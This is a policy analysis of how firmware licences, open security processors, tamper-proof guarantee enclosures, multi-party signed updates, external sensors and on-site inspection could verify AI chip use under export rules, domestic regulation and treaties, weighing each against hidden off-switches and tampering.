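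### How much assurance is enough

The sceptic is also right that nobody can prove unreadable code clean, but reading the code seldom proves that either, and governance often needs less than proof. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents firmware features as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the number of working chips smugglers can obtain. Petrie gives priority to stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips. If defeating the check requires a laboratory and delicate work on each chip, the scheme remains mostly effective.

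Ansari sets different standards for different attackers. For companies and well-funded private groups, cheating should be more expensive than obeying. A state could probably defeat the protection on some of its chips whatever the designers did, so tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find.

Partial assurance of this kind suits verifiers better than owners. If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips can defeat the location check on 5 per cent of them, the verifier loses track of 500 chips. A 5 per cent chance that the firmware hides a remote off-switch also gives an expected loss of 500 chips, but the actual loss would be either none or all 10,000, at a time someone else chooses. An owner who runs a hospital network or an army's computers will care far more about this second risk.

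Closed firmware can supply useful evidence about chips, particularly when other evidence backs it up, so the sceptic's conclusion is too broad. It is much harder to justify giving closed firmware control over chips whose owner distrusts the vendor or the vendor's government.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

A single workaround can also defeat verification on every chip of the same model. In 2021 Nvidia used signed firmware to limit how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that more cards would be available to gamers. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a research funding announcement, cites this limit as a precedent for verifying how people use AI hardware. The limit slowed miners for a while, but by 2022 they had found ways around most of it.

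Petrie argues that an operating licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the limit had to recognise one type of work and a licence only counts clock cycles. That removes one source of mistakes. However, the people who defeated the limit were only after mining profits, and anyone who finds a software workaround can share it with every other owner. A regulator should assume that a licence check on chips costing tens of thousands of dollars each would attract at least as much effort to defeat it.

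### Three uses with different needs

| | Export rules | Domestic supervision | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must believe the reports? | The exporting state | The regulator | Each state, about the other |
| Who must tolerate the firmware? | Foreign buyers | Companies under the regulator's authority | Both states |
| Who could probably get to read it? | The exporting state, if the vendor is one of its companies | The regulator, if the vendor is also domestic | At most the vendor's home state, unless the treaty says otherwise |
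| What is the worst failure? | Restricted chips work in the wrong country | A company hides a large training run | One side cheats unseen, or can disable the other's chips |

**Export rules.** The United States is in the best position to rely on closed firmware, because it can demand answers from Nvidia without a foreign government's consent. Petrie estimates that developers could produce a proof of concept for licensing firmware in three months and a more robust version in six, and that in the best case chips could have it within a year. Petrie infers that the H100 already has the most important features, because Nvidia's product brief lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. If the government could not compel owners of older chips to install the update, it could offer easier access to future chips to those who do. The estimates date from 2024 and rely on public documents,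 so Nvidia's engineers may know of obstacles that outsiders don't.

The main weakness is physical attack. RAND, an American research organisation, made similar proposals in a 2024 report, including a licence without which a chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. But the report, as quoted by Ansari, warned that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie's follow-up, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute (2025)*, acknowledges that a skilled attacker might defeat a firmware licence at a single point of failure. For future chips, it instead proposes the design with thousands of small licence-checking blocks.

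CNAS also says that designers must harden today's features before anyone relies on them against determined opponents. It recommends starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of diversion, then making chips show signs of tampering, and eventually making them resist tampering. It estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

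Starting this way makes sense as long as the government would have approved the exports anyway, because the exporter is then little worse off if the licence check fails. But proposals to reward vendors with market access would encourage officials to approve sales because the chips have a licence check. If the check then failed, a buyer who would otherwise have had no chips could have thousands.

Lennart Heim of RAND and Janet Egan of CNAS have argued for renting AI chips to China instead of selling them. Renting relies much less on firmware, because a cloud company that keeps the chips in its own building can close a customer's account.

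A regulator supervising companies in its own country can rely on courts, business records and staff who might report wrongdoing. Ansari therefore rates cloud companies' billing data, customer identity checks and the classification of workloads as strong fits for domestic regulation, but rates on-chip counting of operations as useful only with caveats. In one cited test, software that analysed signals such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model types. Nobody has systematically tested this software against companies that disguise their work.

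Closed firmware can help a regulator check a company's reports by providing a second set of figures. If a company reports 10^25 operations and its chips' signed counters add up to 3 × 10^25, the regulator can start by asking about the discrepancy. The company could dispute the counters in court, and the regulator could check them against electricity bills, so neither has to accept the firmware's figure as final.

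Heim's other cautions apply most directly to this case. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that centralising those controls could entrench existing power. Publishing the firmware would remove neither danger, since a government can abuse an off-switch even if its code is public. Ansari also cites another assessment by Heim and colleagues that regulators could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

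A domestic regulator may rely on a foreign vendor's firmware. If a German regulator collects counter readings from Nvidia chips in Frankfurt, both the regulator and the company it supervises rely on American firmware. The regulator should give those readings less weight unless EU authorities have obtained and examined the code.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs and to check compliance through firmware in AI chips. China would worry about an off-switch in any Nvidia chips it owned. It would also doubt the reports from Nvidia chips in the United States, because the US government could order Nvidia to sign a special build that undercounted training compute. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, because China could give Huawei a similar order.

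Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counters and hardware off-switches, are also among the least mature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that Heim co-wrote, explain why the hardware is such a problem. They drew on the published literature and 18 expert interviews, and list these difficulties:

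- Hardware security has a mixed record. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken features made by leading companies.
- Chip makers seldom invite top outside laboratories to attack their products before release.
- Better security can reduce performance or delay a product, which gives companies a commercial reason to compromise.
- The verifier may distrust the companies that designed and made the chip.
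- The state under inspection controls the building where the chip operates.
- Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

More encouragingly, Baker and colleagues note that publicly known methods for removing Apple's restrictions now work only on iPhones that have not been updated for several years. Their criticism that Nvidia's GPUs lack a chip region devoted solely to security also looks dated, since Hopper has the FSP as its root of trust. It is unclear, though, whether the FSP is isolated enough to meet the standard their experts had in mind.

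Baker and colleagues still think chip features could eventually offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing. They would use these features as one of six largely independent layers, along with taps on network connections, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If a chip's report and a power meter each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it 25 per cent of the time. Extra layers would not address an owner's fear of an off-switch, however, because a power meter cannot stop a hidden command.

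They also suggest an arrangement that would remove part of that fear. Each state would choose some of its own chips to issue operating licences to the rest, while the other state monitored all communication with the issuing chips. The monitoring state would then know about every licence but could not refuse one. The arrangement would still depend on firmware that stops any unlicensed chip and contains no second, hidden switch.

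### Open security processors

Replacing the closed security processor with an open one could reduce the need for trust. Google and its partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as an open design for a security chip, including its circuits and firmware. Caliptra is a smaller open design, intended to sit inside a larger chip and handle that chip's identity, start-up measurements and attestation. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published the first Caliptra specification in 2022.

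Manufacturers have made commercial chips based on OpenTitan, and Caliptra's developers have released complete designs for chip makers to integrate. But Nvidia's part in Caliptra doesn't make its existing GPUs open. The public documentation for Hopper and Blackwell describes the FSP rather than Caliptra.

An open security processor would let an owner and a regulator read the code that signs a location reply. The chip's many other processors would stay closed, and any of them might be able to stop the arithmetic units. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the factory built the published circuits, and the vendor could still hold the only key that signs firmware. The designs are free, so the main expense would be fitting them into new chips and testing them, and the change would have to wait for the next product generation.

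Rival states might distrust even a fully published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing suspicions that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two published American encryption standards. They propose that experts from both sides design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice. They consider this especially important for physical protection against tampering, which is harder to verify mathematically than code. They also note that open projects have had limited funding, which governments could easily increase.

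### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further. In its design, called flexHEG, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, whose design and code anyone can read. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, sign claims about the work and, if the parties want, enforce rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit, which nobody can trigger remotely, erases the keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

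A guarantee processor is attractive for governance because the AI chip can stay closed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that auditors may find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to verify than code on a purpose-built processor. They favour having the guarantee processor take over the job of the chip's network card, so that it could check the data chips exchange without anyone having to trust the AI chip's internal workings.

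The unread code inside the AI chip would still matter to the owner. Data sent out by a hidden function would have to get past the guarantee processor, and so would a remote command. But the guarantee processor might not recognise a command hidden in ordinary-looking data, and it could not prevent a hidden function from stopping the chip on a set date.

The rules for updates create another risk. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it receives new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. This would keep security fixes current, but whoever approves the updates could also disable the chip by withholding them. This off switch would be better than a hidden one because it would be public.

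FlexHEGs are at an early stage. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports funding of about $4 million and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. It also reports that flexHEGs were not ready for deployment and had no active projects when the post appeared. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is now only weeks away. For a version built into the AI chip, they estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that newer chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the forefront of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster but would give an attacker more chances to separate the parts from the chips.

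They give no firm price, but their rough guess is that AI developers would typically accept an extra 1 to 2 per cent in costs, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent if top-level decision-makers strongly supported the idea. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its data through another processor.

If states cannot agree on one processor, Aarne and Petrie propose using two, one made by each side. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this would raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. Neither side could then forge a report alone, but either could lock the device by making its processor give a wrong answer, which brings back the off-switch problem. This design would therefore suit signed reports much better than control over whether a chip may run.

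### Updates that need several signatures

A chip could also require several parties, such as the vendor, the owner's government and an international body, to sign each firmware update. This addresses the risk that the vendor will later sign different firmware, a risk that reading the current code cannot remove.

The number of signatures matters. Suppose signers decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of approving a harmful update and the same chance of refusing a necessary one.

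| Signatures needed | Chance of accepting a harmful update | Chance of blocking a necessary update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three signatures reduces both risks, whereas requiring all three lets any one party hold up a security fix. Governments do not decide independently of one another, so an owner should examine whether any two signers are likely to act together. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving chips a baseline set of rules to fall back on, similar to a bill of rights, which would limit what later updates could take away.

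A signature provides little assurance if the signer hasn't read the update, so under this method more parties would need to read the code. The closed parts of the chip would also remain closed.

Petrie's firmware design could require several regulators to sign each licence, but the vendor alone would still sign the firmware that checks the licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking keys might transfer the power to approve firmware from the vendor to another party. Ansari considers a related idea, requiring several governments to approve each large training run, speculative because no prototype exists. The extra circuitry would probably be cheap. The main drawbacks would be repeated reviews and slower security fixes.

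### Devices outside the chip

An inspector can also measure the AI chip from outside without opening it. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and other sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Trusted computers then rerun random parts of the declared work and check whether the results and the measurements match the owner's account. A simple power meter is easier for a suspicious owner to trust, because the owner can take a sample meter apart and confirm that it cannot send commands to the chip.

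Baker and colleagues think this avoids the worst hardware problems of on-chip checks, because designers can build the devices for security alone and add them to chips already in use. The two sides would agree on simple, open designs for the devices, watch them being made and scan them before installation. The trusted computers are harder to vet than the sensors. One solution is to keep these computers in a separate secure building, where the verifier operates them and the state under inspection controls what information leaves.

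Outside measurements are less precise. If power readings had a 5 per cent margin of error, a state with 100,000 declared chips could hide the work of 5,000. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, and Ansari found no published figures for how often an inspector relying on it would be wrong. Network taps work only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. The most thorough taps would also require companies to redesign hardware next to the AI chips.

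None of this is ready for a treaty yet. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in both the devices and the analysis. The most precise version might need a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

### Inspectors on site

Inspection depends less than other methods on unread code, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and take a few chips away for examination, all without the vendor's source code. An inspection also cannot switch off a data centre. Baker and colleagues also propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so that a state could not quietly gather enough of them for a secret data centre.

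Inspectors can learn little from visits about what the chips did between them. Visits also require many trained people, and host states will worry about spying, although nuclear inspectors have dealt with this concern for decades by having the host's representatives accompany them. Ansari cites a separate assessment that the most demanding kind of AI audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

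Inspection and closed firmware can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Inspectors can use signed location replies to decide which buildings to visit first, and a visit can reveal whether an owner has opened a chip to steal its key. Using both could be worthwhile for a government enforcing its own export rules, even if the firmware stays closed, provided the firmware only reports and the government does not approve riskier sales because of it.
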